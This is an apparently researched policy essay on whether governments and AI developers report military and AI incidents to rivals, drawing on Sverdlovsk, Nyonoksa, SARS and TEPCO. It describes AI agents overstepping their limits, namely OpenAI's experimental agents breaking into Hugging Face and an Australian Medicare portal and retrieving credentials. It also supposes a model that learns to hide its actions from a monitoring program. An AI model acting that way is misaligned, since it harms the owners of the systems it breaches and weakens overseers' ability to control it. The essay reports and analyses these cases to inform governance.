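The explanation lasted until May 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region's Communist Party in 1979, told a newspaper that the military had been responsible. Scientists then confirmed it. Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples after the KGB confiscated hospital records. Damage in the victims' chests indicated that they had inhaled the spores. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed families to find out where the victims had been during the day on 2 April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the plant, and the dead animals lay further along the same line. Weather records showed the wind had blown in that direction. The team published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the release.

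No rule clearly required Moscow to warn anyone, since the health regulations of the time did not cover anthrax. But the Soviet Union had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the production of such weapons, so reporting the accident would have revealed the programme and a breach of the treaty. The 2005 regulations would require a report today, because a cluster of fatal inhaled anthrax is both serious and unusual, but a government hiding an illegal weapons programme would have nearly the same reasons to lie.

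### The explosion at Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. The defence ministry first said that a liquid-fuelled rocket engine had exploded, two people had died and radiation levels were normal. That same day the nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation, then removed the notice from its website. On 10 August Rosatom acknowledged the five deaths and said its staff had been working on an "isotope power source" for the engine.

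The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network includes Russian stations that sample the air for radioactive particles. Two of them, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on 10 August, and two more, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August. Russian officials said that sending the data was voluntary, which was correct because the treaty has not entered into force. Some stations resumed within about ten days. Whatever the reason for the gap, Russia controlled the instruments most likely to identify the accident.

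Russia did not control all the evidence. Seismic and infrasound stations had recorded the explosion's ground tremors and low-frequency sound. On 26 August Russia's own weather agency published a list of short-lived isotopes it had found, including strontium-91 and barium-140. Outside experts pointed out that these come from nuclear fission, so the accident had probably involved a working reactor. In October an American official told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea floor. Russia has not confirmed this.

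Russia's wording also affected whether the accident was on the Convention's mandatory list, which includes every reactor but includes isotope power sources only in space objects. The accident was outside the list under Rosatom's description, but arguably on it under the American one. Neither description would have created a duty to notify, because no release of safety significance is known to have crossed a border. Norway detected a trace of radioactive iodine that month but could not link it to Nyonoksa.

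Outsiders needed about two months to reach a well-supported account, compared with fifteen years for Sverdlovsk. Better detection shortened the time that secrecy worked, but it did not lead to an honest report. Governments protecting a weapon may let others find out instead of reporting, as the reporting formula predicts when disclosure would harm them more than certain exposure.

### One model for soldiers and civilians

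To exempt weapons from a duty to report AI emergencies, states would need to identify AI systems that are distinctly military, as warheads are. Autonomous drones and missile-guidance software might qualify, but frontier models, which attract most of the concern, do not, because the same trained weights can answer a student's question, write a company's software and summarise intelligence for a military commander.

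The American military already uses commercial AI models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a platform for about three million military and civilian staff that initially offered Google's Gemini. In February 2026 it broke with Anthropic, whose models it had been using on classified networks, because the company refused to permit their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Within days OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work.

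Chinese forces draw on the civilian industry too, although less is public. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, for intelligence work. A year later it reported on Chinese military tenders for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and on a military vehicle that ran on a DeepSeek model. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an opponent. When an army runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer may never learn that anything went wrong.

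If a future agreement exempted "systems with military uses", the exemption would cover every developer with a defence contract, which in the United States includes most of the leading ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking skill. Under such an exemption, the US government could have withheld the whole incident, because OpenAI's models had military uses and any military is interested in hacking skill.

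A narrower exemption would cover only incidents that occur during military use, but military and civilian versions of a model may share weights. If a model on a classified network learns to hide its actions from a monitoring program, the version that millions of civilians use may have the same fault, and the exemption would keep the incident secret. By contrast, a reactor accident aboard a submarine seldom reveals a defect in other countries' power stations.

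### Military exclusions in AI law

Existing AI laws mostly avoid the problem by leaving defence out. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A recital, a passage that helps courts interpret the law, explains that the Act still covers systems marketed for both military and civilian purposes, and that it covers military systems when they are used for policing or humanitarian work. But if an army uses a commercial model only for targeting and the model fails in that use, the exclusion probably covers the incident.

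The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States and the EU signed in 2024, excludes national defence. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract could override the duty to report. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public, so they exclude the armed forces without naming them. When Gomez and colleagues tested their escalation criteria, they also excluded Israel's reported use of AI for targeting because military uses were out of scope.

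These exclusions make sense in domestic law, which isn't designed to prevent wars. If the US–China incident channel copied them, it would leave out the events that the two militaries are most likely to misread. A better exemption would depend on where an incident has effects. A military system's failure could stay secret if it affected only its own network, but any incident that affected the other country would require a warning, whoever operated the system. The nuclear Convention treats naval reactors in roughly this way.

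### The understanding of 19 November

Only Bessent has given an account of what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, speaking on CNBC the next day. No written statement confirms it. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included that in its written account of the meeting.

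In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Bessent described the understanding in three ways. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then in the same sentence that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover a patrol drone choosing its route, while the last would cover an invasion but perhaps not a single missile fired by an automatic defence system. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* noted that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

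Bessent describes no requirement that either side report anything. States have not inferred such a duty from other arms agreements, though one could argue that it is implied, because a promise that neither side can check is worth little unless each admits its failures. Moscow, for example, did not take the Biological Weapons Convention to mean that it had to announce the accident at Sverdlovsk.

The understanding may even discourage reports. If a Chinese drone attacked an American ship because its software malfunctioned, Beijing would want to say quickly that no human had ordered the attack. After 19 November, saying so would also mean admitting that a machine had made a military decision alone. A government in that position might blame an operator instead, and the other side would learn less about the real danger. Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing that a prompt report of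 such a failure would not count as a breach.

Both sides would first need to decide which failures they mean. Liao told VOA that concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or escalate a war were still lacking, and he urged both sides to do "this homework before paying a terrible price". Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would give officials a chance to put the understanding in writing.

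### Secrecy against the risk of accidental war

Sceptics can point to Sverdlovsk and Nyonoksa as evidence that no duty will make a government report a military accident. Armed forces are practised at secrecy, and they control both the accident site and the records. A report may expose an illegal programme or a new weapon, or show an enemy that a weapon does not work. On this view, negotiators should leave out military incidents to protect an agreement on civilian ones. The drafters in Vienna did this in 1986, and the United States might not have signed a treaty that required reports of weapons accidents.

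The argument against exempting military incidents is that rivals most need to hear about them, because they can be mistaken for an attack. A malfunctioning AI agent in a missile-warning network might start a war, while one in customer service will not. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in 1971, when they promised to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents that could cause a war, even though these were the most secret weapons either side had.

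Both views fit the record because some accidents could look more threatening from abroad than others. Nobody abroad could have mistaken the deaths in Sverdlovsk or the explosion at Nyonoksa for an attack on their own country, so Moscow gained almost nothing by explaining them. A burning missile submarine near Bermuda could have looked threatening, and in October 1986 Moscow warned Washington within a day. In the reporting formula, C is 15 and p × L is 8.4 for the military case, so a government reports only if B exceeds 6.6. Fear of an accidental war can raise B that high, but little else is likely to.

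This suggests that governments may report a military AI system that strays into a rival's forces, airspace or warning networks, but will seldom report one that fails on a classified network at home. The first prediction is less secure than it sounds. When an Indian missile crossed into Pakistan in 2022, India did not explain it publicly until two days later. The officer who knows about an accident also decides how soon political leaders hear of it, and he may delay to protect his career.

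A warning can also fail if the government that receives it doesn't pass it to the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile fired from a submarine. The alarm reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before the crews saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Trade negotiators currently lead the US–China dialogue, and an AI notice delivered to them would have to be relayed further than Norway's to reach the people who need it.

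### Notices that describe the effect but not the system

Governments already send warnings that protect others without describing a weapon. Before a missile test, a state normally announces the hours and coordinates of a danger area so that ships and aircraft can keep clear, but it need not say what it is launching. After the explosion at Nyonoksa, port officials closed part of the White Sea to shipping for about a month without explaining what was on the seabed.

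The nuclear Convention allows something similar, because a state must describe an accident's cause only as far as it is relevant to the release of radioactive material across the border.

An AI notice of this kind might warn that an automated system is sending false signals to a certain type of radar, give the time it began and the time it should stop, and state that nobody ordered it. It would not name the unit, the AI model or the purpose. If leaving out those details lowered C from 15 to 9, a government facing the military case would report even with B at 2, because the left side is 10.4, which exceeds 9. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why asking for a modest notice may achieve more than demanding a full account.

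Sometimes an effect reveals the system that caused it, even if the notice doesn't name that system. A cluster of inhaled anthrax cases points to a weapons plant, and the isotopes at Nyonoksa pointed to a reactor. With AI, if the sender reports that an agent has entered an isolated military network, the recipient learns that the sender has an agent capable of doing so. A notice that describes only the effect works best for effects that a simple fault could also have caused, such as a drone going off course or a radar reading that makes no sense.

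Espionage is the hardest case. An agent inside a rival's military network is often there on purpose, so a government can't report a malfunction without admitting an intrusion it ordered. If a spying agent began to damage the computers it was only supposed to watch, its operators would probably try to withdraw it silently. The victim would then discover the damage with no message to suggest that it was unintended. The two governments could agree to accept warnings about such damage without asking why the agent was there, but neither has publicly offered to, and each would be promising to overlook an intrusion into its own defences.

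## Private developers as reporters when governments stay silent

A government can order its armed forces to keep an accident secret, but private companies build most frontier models, and they can warn people abroad without going through diplomats. Developers might therefore report incidents that their governments would rather hide. A developer has the logs, so it should normally know about an incident first. It also has customers, investors and potential plaintiffs abroad, so it could lose more than its government would by hiding an incident from them.

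Events in the summer of 2026 cast doubt on both points. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. Google knew its models had broken into three companies but told the public only when a newspaper asked. Doctors, scientists and nuclear operators faced similar choices long before AI developers did, and some were much more forthcoming than others.

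### Chinese doctors and scientists

On 3 April 2003 China's health minister said Beijing had 12 cases of SARS. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, knew of about 60 in one military hospital. He wrote to two television channels, which did not broadcast his letter, but Time magazine published his figures within days. On 20 April the government dismissed the minister and Beijing's mayor, and the city's official count rose from 37 to 339.

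On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat group that his hospital had seven patients with what looked like SARS. He wanted them to protect themselves. Screenshots spread online that night, and on 3 January police made him sign a reprimand stating that he had spread false information. He caught the new coronavirus and died in February. Wuhan's police withdrew the reprimand after an official inquiry.

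Scientists had to decide whether to publish the genome of the new coronavirus, which laboratories abroad needed to develop tests. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, finished a sequence on 5 January 2020 and told the health authorities. By then the government had instructed laboratories not to release results without permission. On 11 January, with Zhang's agreement, his colleague Edward Holmes in Sydney put the sequence on a public website. China shared official sequences with the world within about a day. On 12 January the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification".

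All three men told outsiders information that officials were withholding, and in two cases the government then published its own figures or data. But they had not caused the outbreaks, so speaking out did not implicate them. Their information was also easy to check. A laboratory in Bangkok with a sample from an infected traveller could compare her virus with Zhang's sequence, whereas an outsider who hears about a contained AI incident has only the developer's records to rely on.

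### Nuclear operators

An AI developer is more like a nuclear operator, which is usually responsible for the faults it would have to report. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, hid such faults for decades. In 1978 control rods slipped out of a reactor there during an inspection, starting a chain reaction that lasted about seven and a half hours. TEPCO kept this secret until 2007. In 1999 rods also slipped at Shika, another Japanese utility's plant, and the reactor ran out of control for 15 minutes. That utility also hid its accident, which Shika's staff might have prevented if TEPCO had told them about the one in 1978.

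In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected reactors for General Electric, told the Japanese government that TEPCO had concealed cracks in its equipment. The regulator passed his details to TEPCO and took two years to make the matter public, when it listed 29 suspected falsifications. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection. TEPCO had a lot to lose from exposure, but for years it could reasonably have thought exposure was unlikely. It was also slow to share bad news that involved no wrongdoing. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit Fukushima Daiichi, but the company did not give the regulator that figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

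Nuclear operators report some faults to each other. After Chernobyl they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which held its first meeting in Moscow in May 1989. Its members run nearly all of the world's commercial nuclear plants, including those in the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. They exchange reports on equipment failures and mistakes, and engineers from other companies visit each plant to look for weaknesses. The findings go to the plant's owner and stay confidential, so an operator can admit a weakness without alarming its customers or helping a hostile government.

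WANO has lasted through several crises between its members' governments, which suggests that engineers in rival states can keep exchanging safety information when politicians are barely speaking. But TEPCO belonged to WANO while it was concealing the 1978 accident, and because WANO's reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell how candid other members are. Power companies rarely compete with plants on another continent, but OpenAI and DeepSeek compete for the same customers, and either could use the other's incident reports to improve its own models.

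### OpenAI's report to Australia

The best documented case of a developer warning a foreign government began on 18 June 2026 in the United States (19 June in Australia). OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model's tasks included researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI expected it to use published statistics.

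Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, released by the Australian government on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed. An agent running the model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found that the server would carry out commands sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. The agent read internal files and created a small test file on the server. Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not notice.

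OpenAI found the break-in only because, after the attack on Hugging Face, it reviewed billions of past training and test runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. At 2:42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia at its public address for reporting security flaws. Nobody opened the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, but rated the impact "low". The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, from New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly.

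| Stage | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had noticed | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Australia had the report but the public did not know | 10 to 24 September | 14 |

The first stage could be shorter, because OpenAI may have found the incident some days before 12 August. Albanese criticized the second stage most. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach.

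OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thought it "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Governments give the same reason for waiting when they are unsure about an outbreak. OpenAI waited 29 days, though it had no diplomatic relationship to protect and its own engineers had the logs. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that when Kwon was asked why nobody had called a minister, he said staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts.

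The first message was inaccurate despite the month of checking. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. On 18 September, officials prepared a briefing for the minister that repeated this assurance. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology published on 28 September, described a broader set of incidents. According to IT-Online's account of the apology, the model had retrieved credentials, among other things, from Services Australia. An early report is still worth having, but a government that relies on one may pass on the developer's mistakes as its own findings.

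Australian officials also worried that OpenAI would say too much. On 18 September, after OpenAI disclosed six other incidents overseas, the minister's staff wondered whether it would announce the Medicare breach before the government did. Services Australia's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. A government that receives a warning can therefore have its own reasons to delay making it public.

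The reporting formula, applied to OpenAI instead of a government, does not easily explain why the company told Australia. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, so the chance of exposure, p, looked low. One explanation is that p was higher than it seemed. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents had done things their users did not intend. With that many organisations informed, and journalists and volunteer researchers looking for more incidents, leaving out one victim would have been risky. OpenAI also wanted to keep doing business in Australia. A developer that had found a single old break-in, with no scandal under way, would have had less reason to report it.

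OpenAI has become faster since then. Kwon told the inquiry that a monitor now raises an alarm during training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that this had let the company alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI is also reviewing its older records, going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Information Age put the cost of the review at more than $500,000 a day.

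Information Age's timeline, which runs to 19 September, includes no warning from the US government, so OpenAI gave Australia information that, as far as the timeline shows, Washington did not. But Australia is an American ally with a free press and a large market for AI. OpenAI would have found it harder to tell a Chinese ministry that one of its models had read files on a government server, and it would have been more important for the ministry to know that this was an accident. The choice of recipient would also matter more, because an email to a public inbox might reach a technician within a day or two while the officials investigating the intrusion heard nothing.

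### Where a company's report can go

No law required OpenAI to tell Australia about the breach. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the inquiry that notifying was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Existing laws on AI incidents mostly require reports to a domestic authority.

| Rule | Deadline for a first report | Recipient |
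|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
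| China's cybersecurity incident measures, in force since November 2025 | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulators and police; for most other operators, the provincial cyberspace office |

Reports filed with California and New York would normally have to pass through Washington to reach Beijing. California's Office of Emergency Services may forward a report to the federal government, but it must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and national security. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed, which Beijing could read, but a yearly summary is too infrequent to serve as a warning.

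China has the shortest deadlines, but they apply only to cybersecurity incidents of at least a "relatively major" grade, and they seem to be aimed at damage to networks in China. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's network, its developer could argue that it had nothing to report. China has separate guidance for generative AI services, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes as the country's first attempt at an emergency playbook for the technology. The guidance sorts incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, into ten categories and four levels of severity. It concerns services in use, so it may not cover an accident in training.

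The EU is the only one of the four that might receive reports from both American and Chinese developers. The AI Act applies to any company that sells a sufficiently capable general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Companies can sign the code of practice to show that they comply, or show it in some other way. If European officials received a report, they could alert Washington to an incident that Beijing would prefer to hide, or the reverse. But they would have to follow the Act's confidentiality rules, and a Chinese company's lawyers would have to decide whether sending the report broke Chinese law.

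Other countries can seldom require developers to report. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, among which they include the EU. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law. Reporting duties mostly came from older rules for other industries and fell more on companies that use AI than on companies that build it. Schwab and colleagues also found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine small related incidents. Such a country usually has to rely on a foreign developer to tell it about an accident voluntarily.

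On 24 September Australia opened an official review of AI. Its scope included AI companies' notification duties and Australia's part in developing common global standards for incident reports, according to the *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C). On 10 November Albanese accepted the review's recommendations, including mandatory reporting, and promised legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the plan includes a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". If other countries pass similar laws, a developer could have to report the same incident to many governments, which would make it harder for its home government to keep the incident secret.

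Developers can also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has an agreement for sharing information about threats and weaknesses in models. No Chinese company belongs to it, and relations between American and Chinese developers are poor. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of its models, and in 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from its services. A Chinese lab would hear of a weakness common to both countries' models sooner if an American company published it than if the company told only the Forum.

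Publication reaches every government at once, and no government can control who else finds out. It is also slow, because companies check the facts, consult lawyers and fix the flaw before they publish. A rival is therefore more likely to learn what happened afterward than to be warned in time.

Employees who speak out are the remaining route. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing the most serious risks if they report them to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not mention foreign governments, and an engineer who wrote privately to Beijing about a model's behaviour could face prosecution for revealing trade secrets. Most would go to a journalist instead, and Jiang Yanyong's letter also reached the world through the press. Staff have won more freedom to do this. In 2024, after the practice became public, OpenAI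 stopped threatening to take back vested shares from departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise it.

### Secrecy law and government pressure

A government can restrict what a private company discloses. Work under a classified contract stays secret, and several leading American developers now work for the military. American courts have also occasionally stopped people without such contracts from publishing. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had used public sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar material. The law behind that order covers nuclear weapons and has no equivalent for AI, so a developer that wanted to publish an account of an ordinary break-in could probably do so.

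Export controls create a more practical obstacle. American rules can require a licence to send technical information to China, but published information generally doesn't need one. A company might therefore be free to describe on its website how a model found a flaw, yet need legal advice before emailing the same description to an official in Beijing. The controls on hacking tools offer a precedent, since they exempt technical information exchanged to fix a flaw or respond to a cyber incident. Washington would lose little by extending that exemption to AI incidents, provided the exemption didn't cover model weights and training methods.

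Under American securities law, a listed company must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the attorney general can delay the disclosure on grounds of national security or public safety. Informal pressure to stay quiet is harder to document. In February 2026 the Pentagon ended its relationship with Anthropic over how the Pentagon could use the company's models. A developer that remembers this may hesitate to tell Beijing something that embarrasses Washington, even if nobody asks it to keep quiet.

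The Chinese government has more ways to silence a company. Rules from 2021 forbid giving details of an unpublished software flaw to foreign organisations or individuals, except the maker of the product. Another law forbids handing data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission. The state-secrets law, tightened in 2024, gives officials wide discretion over what counts as secret. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free tool used in software worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The foundation needed this report to fix the flaw. China's industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

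### Lawsuits and share prices

Even without government pressure, a company's lawyers may advise it to say nothing, because a report can become evidence in a lawsuit and worry investors. To ease these concerns, the EU's code of practice states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although that would not stop a victim from suing. But hiding an incident also has legal risks. In 2022 an American jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation by covering up a 2016 theft of customer data.

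Australia's plan would make silence riskier and reporting less costly. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of an Australian news story, said companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. In the formula, a penalty for concealment raises L and the protection lowers C. Suppose a developer finds an old break-in that the victim has not noticed. Reporting it brings a benefit, B, of 1 and a cost, C, of 6. Outsiders have a 30 percent chance of finding out, and exposure costs 10, so the left side is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 and the developer keeps quiet. It would still keep quiet if protection alone lowered C to 5. A penalty of 8 for concealment raises L to 18 and the left side to 6.4, so the developer reports with or without the protection. If the incident never left the developer's network and the chance of exposure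 is only 5 percent, the left side is 1.9 and the developer stays silent under the same law.

Australia would also need to find out about the concealment before it could punish anyone. The same article noted that Australian police had not investigated the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face any penalty.

### American and Chinese developers

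American developers have disclosed incidents on their own, under pressure from reporters and after victims came forward. Chinese developers have a thinner public record. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek reportedly tested whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but did not publish the results. Seventeen leading Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and five more joined an updated version in July 2025. The passages Zhang and colleagues quote commit companies to test their models and fix their weaknesses, but do not mention telling anyone abroad.

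This does not show that Chinese executives are less honest. An American company that admits an accident faces hearings, lawsuits and bad press, but can usually choose whom to tell and when. A Chinese company that told foreigners before its own regulator would risk penalties, as Alibaba's experience illustrates. Its safest course is to report to the authorities and let them decide whom else to tell. Beijing may therefore learn of a Chinese incident sooner than Washington learns of an American one, but Washington may hear less about the Chinese incident.

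Chinese authorities take AI emergencies seriously. In April 2025 Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, and that year's national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. This gives officials a reason to collect reports from companies. Whether officials pass those reports to Washington depends on the same calculation as any other report to a rival.

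Developers are less likely to be the first to know about an accident with an open-weight model, because it runs on other people's computers. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so if one of them gets out of control at a Brazilian company, that company will have the logs, and the developer in Hangzhou may learn about it from the news. The developer would still be the first to know about an accident during its own training and testing, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal.

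### When a company's report adds something

A developer's warning helps most when an incident has reached a foreign victim and the developer's government would prefer to say nothing. The developer then has a practical reason to contact the victim, who can change stolen passwords or shut down a server. If the developer reports only to its own government, the rival still depends on that government to pass the warning on.

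A rough calculation illustrates the difference, assuming the routes work independently. Suppose the developer's government passes on three incidents in ten, as in the earlier example, the developer has a 50 percent chance of telling the foreign victim directly, and there is a 20 percent chance of a leak or publication. The rival then has a 72 percent chance of hearing by at least one route (1 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8). A contained incident has no victim to tell. If the government passes on only 6 percent of such incidents, the rival has a 25 percent chance of hearing (1 − 0.94 × 0.8), mostly through leaks and publication. If the government classifies the incident, forbids the company to speak and does not report it, and the chance of a leak falls to 5 percent, the rival hears of one incident in twenty.

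The reporting routes are unlikely to be fully independent, because a company that fears its government will probably tell neither the victim nor the press. Developers can still make up for much of a government's silence about spillover incidents, but for little of its silence about contained ones unless they publish those incidents or an employee talks.

A company can also undermine a government's message. If OpenAI had told a Chinese ministry on Monday that no credentials were taken, and the American government had said on Wednesday that some were, Chinese officials might have suspected a cover-up. The simplest precaution is for a developer to send the same short notice to the victim and to its own government at the same time, and label anything it has not yet checked.

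A government can also make a company's report more credible. A Chinese official who receives an email from an American developer cannot tell whether it is sincere, whether the company is working for American intelligence, or whether the sender is an impostor. Confirmation through the US–China incident channel would at least establish who sent it. The channel would then be useful even when Washington would never have raised the subject first, because confirming something the other side already knows reveals much less than announcing it.
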